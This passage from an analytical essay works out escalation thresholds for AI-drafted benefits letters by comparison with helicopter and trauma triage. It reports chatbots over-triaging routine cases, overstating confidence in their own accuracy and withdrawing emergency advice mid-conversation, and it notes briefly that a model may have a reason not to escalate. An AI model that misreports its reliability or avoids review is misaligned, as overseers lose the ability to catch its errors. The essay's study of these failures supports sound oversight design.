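| $400 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 3.9% |

However expensive errors become, the threshold in the last column never falls below 3.2% (0.02 ÷ 0.62). Below that point, review creates more wrong letters than it prevents, so even free review would do harm. Very expensive errors therefore don't justify reviewing everything if reviewers can introduce errors of the same kind.

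The threshold falls when a reviewer's mistake costs less. For example, if a software agent asks permission to delete a folder, wrongly allowing the deletion might cost $400, while wrongly blocking it might cost $20 in delay. The threshold is then (4 + 0.02 × 20) ÷ (0.60 × 400 + 0.02 × 20), or 1.8%, compared with 4.8% in the table. An office should therefore price the reviewer's own mistakes separately from the mistakes the reviewer is there to catch.

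The same prices show what each of the two gates is worth per day, compared with having no gate at all.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | $17,040 saved | $4,520 saved |
| Corrects 60% | $9,440 saved | $3,080 lost |
| Corrects 60%, spoils 2% | $8,840 saved | $9,940 lost |

Gate B meets the 4% threshold on average, since 5.2% of the drafts it escalates in the top row are wrong. But if it escalates everything Gate A does plus 3,130 more drafts, none of the extra drafts is wrong, because both gates catch the same 190 errors. Reviewing those extra drafts costs $12,520 a day and gains nothing. To check whether a threshold is in the right place, the office should look at the drafts just above it, because the average for all escalated drafts can hide thousands of worthless reviews.

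The $4 is also an average, and it holds only while the queue is short enough for reviewers to stay accurate.

### What a needless flight costs in lives

A needless helicopter flight costs money, makes the helicopter unavailable to other patients and puts the crew at risk of a crash. The crash risk is the easiest of these to compare with the benefit of flying, because both can be counted in lives.

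The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, collects data on flight hours and accidents from air ambulance operators. FAA (2022) covers 2021, FAA (2023) covers 2022, and the FAA's *Helicopter Air Ambulance (HAA) Operations Data* covers 2023.

| Year | Hours flown | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 500,691 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
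| 2022 | 518,251 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 528,313 | 6 | 2 | 0.38 |

The FAA gives a fatal accident rate of 0.57 for 2023, which doesn't match its own count of two fatal accidents. Two fatal accidents in 528,313 hours give a rate of 0.38, and three would give 0.57. The FAA lists three accidents as causing injuries, so whoever calculated the rate may have used that count by mistake. Alternatively, the rate may be right and the count of two wrong.

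Later figures are less complete. *US helicopter industry enjoys record safe year in 2024* (Huber, 2025) reports two fatal air ambulance accidents in 2024, from FAA data, but not the hours flown. If air ambulances flew about as many hours as in 2023, the rate was again near 0.38. Vertical Aviation International (2025) also counts two fatal accidents in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, but that year includes the last three months of 2024, so the two counts may share an accident. With so few accidents, one crash changes a year's rate a lot. The rate for 2021 to 2023 combined was only 0.13.

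A cautious estimate uses the printed 0.57 and assumes a one-hour flight with three crew members, all of whom die in a fatal accident. The expected number of crew deaths is then 3 × 0.57 ÷ 100,000, or about 0.00002 after rounding up, which is one death per 50,000 needless flights. The assumption that everyone dies is pessimistic. *EMS Helicopter Crashes* (Baker, Grabowski and colleagues, 2006) studied 182 US crashes between 1983 and 2005 and found at least one survivor in 37% of the fatal ones.

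The benefit of flying is the patient's extra chance of survival. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Helicopter Versus Ground Emergency Medical Services for Trauma Scene Transport* (2013), Delgado, Staudenmayer and colleagues calculated that flying would need to save at least 1.6 more lives per 100 seriously injured patients to be worth its cost. If crew deaths were the only drawback and the flight delivered exactly that benefit, the threshold would be 0.00002 ÷ 0.016, or about 0.1%. A dispatcher would send the helicopter for any patient with more than a 1 in 800 chance of serious injury. The 1.6 figure is a required benefit, not a measured one, but even a benefit one-tenth as large would put the threshold at only a little over 1%.

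So average crew risk can't be the reason a service would withhold a helicopter from a patient with, say, a 10% chance of serious injury. The reason must be money or the needs of other patients.

### What it costs in money

Delgado and colleagues modelled whether an adult injured 55 miles from a trauma centre should go there by air or by road. They followed simulated patients through the journey, the hospital stay, the first year and the rest of their lives. Flying cost $5,700 more than driving and could improve survival only for patients with at least one serious injury. Delgado and colleagues count the 47% of flown patients who had only minor injuries as over-triaged, because they gained nothing from flying.

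The model measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than one full year. Delgado and colleagues set a cost ceiling of $100,000 per QALY gained. Flying had to reduce deaths among the seriously injured by 17% to meet that ceiling, and by 33% to meet one of $50,000. The reduction had to be 28% for a 95% chance of meeting the $100,000 ceiling, given the uncertainty in all the inputs.

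(The paper converts the 17% to 1.6 lives per 100 from a baseline death rate of 7.6%, but 17% of 7.6 is 1.3. Its figures fit if 7.6% is the death rate of the patients who flew, which would make the rate by road about 9.2%. The difference is too small to matter here.)

The model also includes a 0.000009 chance of a fatal crash on a 55-mile flight, somewhat above recent FAA rates for a full hour of flying, and counts each crash as a loss of 120 QALYs. The expected loss is about 0.001 QALYs per flight, or $108 at the ceiling of $100,000 per QALY. The expected cost of replacing the helicopter adds about $38. These amounts are small compared with the $5,700 cost of the flight itself, and Delgado and colleagues found that their conclusions held across the whole range of crash risks they tried.

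Over-triage had a much larger effect. The first three columns below come from their results, and the last is the required number of lives multiplied by the share of patients with serious injuries.

| Share of patients flown who had minor injuries | Required cut in deaths among the seriously injured | Lives saved per 100 seriously injured | Lives saved per 100 flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
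| 18% (lowest region) | 12% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 47% (national average) | 17% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 68% (highest region) | 25% | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The last column barely changes. At these prices a flight pays for itself if it saves about 0.8 lives per 100 patients flown, whatever the mix of injuries. That gives a threshold for the individual patient:

probability of serious injury > 0.008 ÷ gain in survival if seriously injured

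With a survival gain of 1.6 percentage points, the threshold is 50%. It was 0.1% when only crew deaths were counted, so nearly all of the difference comes from the financial cost. If the flight raised a seriously injured patient's survival by five points, the threshold would fall to 16%. This is a good reason to look for patients who gain a lot from flying, as the AMPT score is meant to do.

It isn't clear that real flights achieve the required benefit. The largest study that Delgado and colleagues discuss covered 223,475 journeys and estimated 1.5 lives saved per 100 severely injured patients taken to top-level trauma centres, just short of the requirement. Its estimated gain in the odds of survival fell from 16% to 7% when the researchers left out road patients who had probably been too close to a hospital to need a helicopter. An Oklahoma study found a 33% reduction in deaths, but it didn't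 exclude such patients. Flying could also meet the $100,000 ceiling without saving any extra lives if less disability gave survivors who flew a quality of life just 0.01 higher on the model's scale.

*Comparing the air medical prehospital triage score with current practice* (Brown, Smith and colleagues, 2018) modelled what would happen if US crews used the AMPT score to decide which patients to fly. Current practice cost $255,333 for each QALY it gained over using the score, and it was the worse choice in 85% of simulations. Both options use helicopters, so this figure is the cost of the extra health gained by choosing patients differently, not the cost of using helicopters instead of ambulances. When Brown and colleagues assumed that 20% of patients had severe injuries and that only those patients could benefit, the cost per QALY fell to $176,686, still well over the ceiling.

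Both models use average prices, but cancelling one flight may save quite a different amount. Delgado and colleagues took their $5,700 from US government payment rates, which have to cover the pilot, the base and the helicopter as well as the fuel. Most of those costs stay the same if the helicopter sits idle for an hour. The cost argument therefore applies more strongly to deciding how many helicopters to buy than to deciding whether to send one that is already waiting.

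For that helicopter, being unavailable to someone else matters more than the risk to the crew. If there is a 5% chance that another seriously injured patient will need it during a one-hour flight, and that patient then loses the same 1.6 percentage points of survival, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.016, or 0.0008 lives. This is 40 times the crew risk. If both patients would gain equally, the threshold based on lost availability alone is 5%, the chance that someone else will need the helicopter. The busier the service, the higher the threshold.

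It is hard to say how often this happens. US operators accepted 129,586 requests to fly to the scene of an emergency in 2023 and declined 143,281, but the FAA doesn't record why. Bad weather probably explains many refusals, and several operators may have declined the same call. Sending an ambulance by road also makes its crew unavailable for other emergencies. Delgado and colleagues note that rural crews are often reluctant to make long journeys, and their model leaves out the emergencies those crews would miss.

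### Nights and bad weather

Some flights are much more dangerous than the average. Aherne, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Systems Safety Risk Analysis of Fatal Night Helicopter Emergency Medical Service Accidents*, put the average fatal accident rate from 1995 to 2013 at 0.64 per 100,000 hours by day and 2.35 by night. They had to estimate night flying hours, so the ratio between the two rates is approximate. Even at the night rate, a one-hour flight carries about 0.00007 expected crew deaths, and the threshold based on crew risk stays below half a percent.

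Newer data complicate the comparison, because accidents of all kinds seem to be no more common per hour flown at night than by day. Baumgartner, Durham and colleagues (2024), in *Human Factors Analysis of Helicopter Air Ambulance Accidents, Incidents, and Events (2013-2023)*, found that 19 of 53 accidents, or 36%, happened at night, while in 2021 to 2023 crews flew 41 to 43% of their hours at night. Night accidents may still be deadlier. Of the crashes that Baker and colleagues studied, 56% of those in darkness were fatal, compared with 24% of the others. In cloud or fog that forced the pilot to rely on instruments, 77% were fatal, compared with 31% in clear conditions. These percentages don't measure how likely a crash is.

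For a patient with an even chance of serious injury, a benefit of 1.6 percentage points saves 0.008 expected lives. Expected deaths among a three-person crew would cancel that out only if the flight had about a 1 in 375 chance of a fatal crash, which is more than 450 times the FAA's published rate for 2023. A flight into fog with a pilot who is out of practice on instruments might be that dangerous. Of the 32 fatal night accidents that Aherne and colleagues examined, 27 happened when the air was within 4°C of the temperature at which fog and low cloud form. But their data don't include flights that got through the same conditions safely, so we can't calculate a risk per flight from them. A dispatcher can't rely on the average crash rate for such flights, and since 2014 the FAA has required a formal risk assessment before each mission.

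Small risks also add up for the people who take them every day. Baker and colleagues multiplied the 2000 to 2004 rate of 1.8 fatal crashes per 100,000 hours by a 20-year career at 20 flying hours a week, and got a 37% chance of being in a fatal crash. At 0.38 per 100,000 hours, the same calculation gives about 8%. A price per flight doesn't show that the crew accepts the risk thousands of times and the patient only once.

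### Harms that don't fit a single price

The benefits office has similar trouble with its $100 figure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they assume fixed, known costs, and that in practice both costs may be uncertain or depend on the context. The assumption does little harm for a wrong postcode, but much more for errors that are rare and severe, that can't be undone, or that occur in many letters at once.

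Suppose one draft in 10,000 would wrongly end a claim and lead to an eviction, a harm the office prices at $20,000. The expected cost is $2 per draft, so a $4 review isn't worth it. If the true figure is three in 10,000, the expected cost is $6 and the review is worth it. The break-even rate is two in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the real rate is lower, the office would have to check about 15,000 drafts and find no such error. Helicopter operators face the same difficulty. They flew more than a million hours in 2021 and 2022 without a fatal accident, then had at least two in 2023, and none of those years alone gives a reliable rate.

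For rare harms, then, the formula is only as reliable as two guesses, about the harm's probability and its severity. It is still useful for showing which guess matters. But if a plausible change in either one reverses the answer, the office shouldn't present the threshold as a calculated result.

An error costs less if it can be undone. The office's $100 might come from assuming that 80% of claimants notice a wrong letter and ring up, which costs $25 to put right, while the other 20% don't notice and lose $400 each. Then 0.80 × 25 + 0.20 × 400 = 100. If nobody could reverse the error, it would cost $400 every time, and the threshold with perfect reviewers would fall from 4% to 1%. An office that makes letters easier to correct can therefore safely escalate fewer of them.

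Some irreversible harms shouldn't be averaged with other losses. Ten thousand losses of $100 and one loss of $1 million count the same in an expected-cost calculation, but correct letters to other claimants don't compensate a family that loses its home. An office may reasonably require review of every action that could cause such harm, as long as reviewers are good enough to help. This is less efficient, but the office doesn't have to rely on a tiny probability that it can't verify.

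Errors can also repeat, and this is where AI systems differ most from helicopter dispatch. One needless flight doesn't cause others, but an assistant that misreads a new regulation may make the same mistake in 500 letters in one morning. The basic formula treats each draft separately and values a successful review at $100. If the first review exposes the misreading and lets the office stop all 500 letters, that review is worth $50,000. Reviewing the other 499 is then worth very little, because the office already knows about the problem. This is a good reason to review a few drafts of every kind, including those with high confidence scores, but it doesn't justify a lower threshold for all 10,000.

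### Who sets the prices

In the model used by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the person who delegates the task also pays for the review and bears the loss from any error. The benefits office pays for its reviews, but the claimant bears most of the loss from an error. If the office counts only its own costs, a wrong letter might cost it $15 to reissue. The threshold with perfect reviewers is then 4 ÷ 15, or 27%, compared with 4% when the claimant's losses count. The office could follow the formula and still send out, without review, drafts that have a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

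The risks and costs of an air ambulance flight also fall on people who don't decide to send it. The crew bears the crash risk, the insurer pays for the flight, and the receiving hospital may lose money on the patient. In New South Wales, *Helicopter Emergency Medical Services (HEMS) over-triage and the financial implications* compared what hospitals spent on patients flown from the scene with the average costs at similar hospitals, to estimate how far their funding might fall short. The gap was 14% of treatment costs for patients with minor to moderate injuries and about 4% for the severely injured. Treating a severely injured patient cost more than four times as much, but the total gap for each group was between A$270,000 and A$280,000 in a year. A dispatcher who considers only the flight's budget would miss this cost to hospitals.

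Delgado and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting costs to society. But somebody still has to decide what a year of healthy life (a QALY) is worth, and that choice matters more than anything known about crashes. At $50,000 per QALY, flights must save about 2 lives per 100 patients flown. If flying raises survival by only 1.6 percentage points, even a patient who is certain to be seriously injured doesn't qualify for a flight.

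When an organisation sets an escalation threshold, it implicitly decides how much worse an error is than a review, even if it never discusses the question. If it escalates every draft with more than a 1% chance of error, and its reviewers are perfect, it is treating an error as 100 times as bad as a review. With its 20% cut-off for new warning signs, the 2011 panel for the US trauma guideline was in effect treating a missed serious injury as only five times as bad as a trip to a trauma centre. The panel almost certainly didn't believe that, but it chose a percentage without working out the ratio it implied. An office that lets its AI model decide when to escalate is also accepting a ratio it hasn't worked out, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models' implicit thresholds vary widely.

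The office could instead publish its prices and ask claimants' representatives to challenge them. The two sides don't need to agree on one number. Suppose the office thinks a typical error costs $50 and the representatives think it costs $400. If reviewers correct 60% of errors and spoil 2% of good drafts, the escalation thresholds are 16.1% and 4.8%. Both sides would escalate a draft with a 30% chance of error and release one with a 2% chance, so they only need to argue about drafts that fall between the two thresholds.

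## Choosing the signals that trigger escalation

The gate needs a signal to identify which drafts are above the threshold. A signal is any information available before a draft goes out that indicates how likely an error is, such as the type of letter or the assistant's stated confidence. If the signal is poor, even a carefully set threshold sends reviewers the wrong drafts.

### Moving the threshold and improving the signal

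Moving a gate's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better signal can reduce both because it separates wrong drafts from good ones more cleanly. Raising Gate B's threshold could cut its needless escalations from 3,430 to 300, but the gate would then probably miss many of the 190 errors it now catches, so it needs a better signal to match Gate A.

Researchers often measure the quality of a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen case that needs escalation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case that doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set.

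*Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* describes a Norwegian hospital that adopted new rules for calling its trauma team, which provided for a reduced team as well as the full one. Under-triage fell from 28.4% to 19.1%, while the share of call-outs that were unnecessary rose from 61.5% to 71.6%, as one would expect from a lower threshold.

The difference between ambulance crews at the same hospital looks more like the effect of a better signal. Under the old rules, under-triage was 9.4% when an anaesthetist had attended the patient before hospital and 61.8% when one had not. The share of call-outs that were not needed was 51.9% with an anaesthetist and 79.1% without. An anaesthetist can examine a patient more expertly, which should reduce both errors. But anaesthetists probably also go to worse accidents, where severe injuries are more common and easier to spot, so their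 skill may not explain the whole gap.

### Likelihood ratios

AUROC suits a score with many possible values. For a single warning sign, which is either present or absent, the likelihood ratio is more convenient:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ over-triage rate

A sign's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it in cases that need the higher response divided by the probability of seeing it in cases that don't. A ratio of 1 means the sign carries no information. If we treat each gate's decision as a sign, Gate A has a likelihood ratio of 31 and Gate B has a ratio of 2.7.

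The odds of an error in a case with a given sign are the base rate of errors, expressed as odds, multiplied by the sign's likelihood ratio. If a sign appears in 50% of wrong drafts and 10% of good ones, its likelihood ratio is 5. With a base rate of 2%, 10,000 drafts include 100 wrong ones with the sign and 980 good ones with it, so 9% of the drafts with the sign are wrong. With a base rate of 20%, the sign appears in 1,000 wrong drafts and 800 good ones, so 56% of the drafts with it are wrong.

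The 2021 US trauma panel dropped the 2011 panel's 20% cut-off for positive predictive value because that value depends on the base rate. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 5 would meet the cut-off in a study with a 20% base rate but miss it in one with a 2% base rate, although it is equally informative in both.

The newer panel added a sign if its likelihood ratio was at least 2 or its AUROC was at least 0.60. Newgard and colleagues call a ratio of 2 to 4 a small effect, 5 to 9 a moderate one and 10 or more a large one. The panel considered removing a sign if its ratio was between 1.0 and 1.5 in several studies. It treated these limits as guides. For example, it kept ground-level falls in older people, which have a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.9, as something for crews to weigh in their own judgement, but added the condition of a significant blow to the head.

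The benefits office can calculate the ratio it needs from its threshold. With perfect reviewers, the threshold is 4% and a sign with a ratio of about 2 justifies a review. With the imperfect reviewers assumed earlier, the threshold is 10.6% and the ratio must be nearly 6.

A useful sign can still miss most of the cases that matter. Systolic blood pressure below 90 has a ratio of 3.8, but it appears in only 19% of seriously injured patients. The panel accepted such signs because a patient needs only one of them to qualify, so a long list catches more patients than any single sign does. But the false alarms also add up. If a gate uses ten unrelated signs that each appear in 5% of good drafts, it will escalate 40% of the good drafts.

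Signs also tend to overlap. One sign with a ratio of 5 raises a 2% chance of error to 9%. A second, independent sign with the same ratio brings the combined ratio to 25 and the chance to 34%. But if the second sign appears only in drafts that have the first, and is equally common among the good and wrong drafts in that group, the chance stays at 9%. An office that multiplies the ratios without checking for overlap will overestimate the risk.

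### What helicopter dispatchers go by

Over-triage for the physician teams in south-east Norway looks much worse as a share of responses (74–80%) than as a share of the incidents that didn't warrant a team (10–11%). Under-triage was 20–32%.

Dispatchers failed to send a team to 49–61% of the complex incidents (the under-triage rate), but in many of these no team was free or could have saved time. Samdal and colleagues did not count such incidents as misses, which lowered the rate to 20–32%. Their counts suggest that they still included these incidents, about 380 of them, in the total. Removing them from the total as well would give 28–45%, a fairer estimate of how often dispatchers missed an incident where a team could have helped.

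The dispatchers' decisions had a likelihood ratio of between 3.4 and 4.9, based on the unadjusted figures. This is a small effect on the trauma panel's scale, and the poor information the dispatchers recorded may help to explain it. Norway had no specific criteria for sending physician teams. The code dispatchers recorded most often, in 23% of incidents, was that the police or fire brigade wanted an immediate response. More than two-thirds of the codes were similarly vague.

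Sending more teams on the same information would have meant fewer misses but more wasted journeys. That might still have been worthwhile, because Samdal and colleagues found only seven incidents in the year in which a needless response deprived another complex incident of a team. So the dispatch threshold may have been too high, as well as the signal being too weak.

*The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) reviews 18 studies and rates most of the evidence as low or very low quality. For helicopter dispatch to major trauma, it lists 44% over-triage and 20.6% under-triage, both from one Dutch study of 420 patients. But it also lists a sensitivity of 87.7%, a specificity of 45.3% and a positive predictive value of 48.4% for that study, which imply 12.3% under-triage and either 54.7% or 51.6% over-triage, depending on the denominator. Perhaps one set of figures describes the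 written criteria and the other what dispatchers did. The sensitivity and specificity give a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, so the criteria were a weak signal at any threshold.

Some kinds of criteria are much more informative than others. In *Validity of helicopter emergency medical services dispatch criteria for traumatic injuries*, Ringburg, de Ronde and colleagues (2009) found 49 criteria in 34 publications, but only five publications had tested the accuracy of any of them. The table below gives their main results, with likelihood ratios calculated from the sensitivity and specificity.

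| Criterion | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of consciousness | 143 flown patients | 93% | 85% | 6.2 |
| Low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale | 3,861 children | 98% | 96% | 25 |
| Abnormal breathing rate | 143 flown patients | 52% | 77% | 2.3 |
| Abnormal blood pressure | 143 flown patients | 33% | 77% | 1.4 |
| Trapped in the wreckage | 143 flown patients | 43% | 45% | 0.8 |
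| How the injury happened, or its anatomy | 333 flown patients | 87% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Age or existing illness | 333 flown patients | 56% | 45% | 1.0 |

Consciousness looks by far the best sign, and a bystander on the phone can usually say whether someone is awake. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because one study is from 1986 and the other covers only children. Both also defined need by the patient's calculated probability of survival, which normally includes the consciousness score, so consciousness was partly being tested against itself.

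Criteria based on how the injury happened, such as a high-speed crash or a long fall, have a positive predictive value of 27% when used alone. Ringburg and colleagues conclude that such criteria cause a lot of over-triage. Whether 27% reflects a strong or weak signal depends on the base rate. The likelihood ratio would be about 15 if the base rate were 2.4%, but only 1.5 if it were 20%. The 27% figure comes from a study of 574 decisions to send a helicopter, where the base rate was probably high, so their conclusion is likely to be right.

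That study also reported only 1.2% over-triage, because it counted a flight as justified if it followed the service's own protocol. Ringburg and colleagues judged flights by the patients' injuries instead and put over-triage near 50%. An AI team makes the same mistake if it counts an escalation as correct just because it followed the gate's rules.

### Chatbots that triage patients

Health chatbots do a similar job to dispatchers when they tell people how soon to seek care, and researchers have begun to measure how often the chatbots over-triage and under-triage. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports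 that the tool under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases suitable for home care.

The tool had four answers to choose from, ranging from staying at home to going to an emergency department now. With only two answers, high rates of both over-triage and under-triage would mean a weak signal. With four, a tool that ranks cases well can also make both errors if it avoids the extreme answers, because two of its thresholds are in the wrong place.

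The 51.6% figure also rests on just four of the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and a physician who audited the replication's answers did not agree that the asthma patient needed an emergency department at once.

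Six other models received the same four cases. Under-triage was 17% when the models answered the original exam-style prompt, 50% when they answered a patient's message in prose, and 21% when they answered that message with a single letter. Every under-triaged prose answer advised same-day care, often with instructions to go to an emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms got worse, but the scoring system treated this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Any office testing a gate should check whether the answer format changes its results.

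In the same experiment, measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results were a better signal. Each case had one version with measurements and one with only symptoms and history. Out of 720 judgements on each version's prose answers, the measurements reduced under-triage from 103 to 34 and over-triage from 94 to 76. Both errors fell because the models had more information, not because they had become more or less cautious.

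Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots under-triaged only 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies but over-triaged 54% of routine cases and 80% of cases needing an assessment within a week. The chatbots ranked cases by urgency about equally well and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more.

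Weilnhammer and colleagues then worked out a correction for each chatbot that converted its answers to different urgency levels. When they applied these corrections to newly worded messages about the same cases, accuracy rose and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. This suggests that an office can fix a misplaced threshold without changing the model, although nobody has shown that the corrections work on new patients.

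Each of these tests used a single message. In longer simulated conversations, *SIM-UT* (2026) found that health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India could recognise an emergency and then withdraw their advice to get help. The developers fixed these failures before releasing the revised safety features or expanding the services. A gate that checks only the first message or only the last could miss such a reversal.

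### Rules based on the type of action

The simplest gate for an AI system is a fixed rule, such as "hold every letter that stops a payment". Suppose the assistant drafts 300 such letters a day and 30 of them are wrong. The rule has a likelihood ratio of 5.4, slightly higher than that of the Norwegian dispatchers' decisions, but it misses the other 170 wrong replies.

Of the held letters, 10% are wrong, just below the 10.6% threshold for an ordinary letter. The rule can still be worthwhile, because wrongly stopping a payment does more harm than most errors. If such an error costs $400 instead of $100, the threshold for these letters falls to 7.1%. The type of action is often a better guide to the cost of an error than to its likelihood.

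Fixed rules are also easy to check, and they needn't be crude. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a telephone triage system in which a language model interprets what the patient says, while fixed medical guidelines determine the level of care. The system chose the right level 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the language model alone, and over-triage fell from 44% to 2%. But these results depend on good guidelines, and a benefits office may not have any as detailed.

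People may also ignore rules that escalate too often, whereas software will follow them every time. Ringburg and colleagues cite a 2005 Dutch study which estimated that strictly following the existing protocols would have led to seven times as many helicopter dispatches.

For software agents, a rule can also stop an action before it happens. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that handing over a task is most useful before the agent does something irreversible. It also distinguishes handing over a task from asking a question. If the agent only needs to know which folder the user meant, asking takes less effort than a full review.

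### A model's own confidence

Many proposed gates use the model's stated confidence, and here the comparison with helicopter dispatch breaks down. A paramedic takes a patient's pulse from outside, and the reading doesn't depend on how ill the patient feels. A model's confidence is its own report. If the assistant misreads a regulation, the same misreading can produce both a wrong letter and a high confidence score. (A model may also have a reason not to escalate, which is a separate problem.)

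*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, and that models have learned how people express confidence without learning how often those people are right. This explains why stated confidence can be unreliable, but whether it still contains any information has to be tested for each model and task.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. Because 2% of the assistant's drafts are wrong, a score of 98% on every draft would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the gate no basis for escalating one draft over another.

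A model can also overestimate its chances of success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis. Across 87 conjectures, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3%. Its estimates had a Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

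Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. A high estimate therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 for success. This figure is rough because there were only nine successes, and the model had chosen the conjectures itself, keeping only those it gave at least a 50% chance. Still, an office with a model like this could set its cut-off by checking how often drafts at each confidence level turn out to be wrong, rather than taking the stated percentages at face value.

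That repair works only if the scores vary enough. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. In the harder of two conditions, where the relevant evidence was buried, it gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. A gate that escalated every answer below 90 would have caught only four of the 26 wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one, so the problem doesn't affect all current models equally.

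The psychiatric triage study found even less variation in confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency, so escalating the less confident ratings would have caught none of those misses.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 slightly older models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of the one person who took the test. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did worst of all. An office therefore can't assume that a model update will leave its gate working as before.

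### When a model decides whether to escalate

An office can also skip the score and let the model choose between acting and escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. In a fifth task, which used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, every model escalated most cases.

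Each model made a prediction and then decided whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs it also received an accuracy signal, for example that a simple statistical model was right on about 91% of similar loan applications. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this figure to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. A threshold of 53% implies that an error is about twice as bad as an escalation, and Llama 4 Maverick's 92% implies that it is about 12 times as bad, although the models were given no information about how bad either outcome was. Model size did not predict the threshold, since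 GPT-5-nano's was 91%, far above that of the larger GPT-5-mini.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the accuracy signal and measuring how often the model escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition, and underestimated it in most of the rest. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. An office that checks only the average across all its letters could miss errors like these.

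DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to improve the decisions of two models. They told the models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the best threshold at 75%, and let them reason for longer. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the better choice by that weighting.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
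| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Told the costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The combination worked best for both models. Telling Qwen the costs made almost no difference unless it could also reason about them.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on worked answers that showed how to use the accuracy figure to calculate expected cost and choose the option where it was lower. Qwen then made the right choice in 98 to 100% of cases on every task, including the film task, which was not in its training.

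Without the accuracy signal, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It chose correctly only 48 to 68% of the time at the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact figure matters most. So the training had taught the model to apply the threshold formula but not to identify the cases it was likely to get wrong.

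### Scores from outside the model

The accuracy signal in that experiment came from a decision tree, a simple statistical model trained on past cases. The benefits office could build something similar from drafts that caseworkers have already checked, using features such as the type of benefit, the number of changes to a claim and whether the letter quotes a payment. The score would be closer to a pulse reading than the assistant's confidence is, because it would be based on recorded errors. It would need regular checks, because changes in the regulations or the mix of claims could make it less accurate.

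A second language model can also read each draft and score its risk. This may catch errors that simple features miss, but the score is also generated text, and the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. The office should test the score against checked drafts, as it would any other warning sign.

Another option is to have several models answer independently and escalate when they disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) studied this in content moderation, using the models' reasoning as well as their verdicts. It treats a case as a candidate for human review when the models raise similar considerations but reach opposite conclusions. Choosing cases by the pattern of disagreement worked better than using only the verdicts or the amount of disagreement. This is plausible because opposite conclusions drawn from the same facts may reflect a real judgement call, whereas if the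 models mention different facts, some may have missed something.

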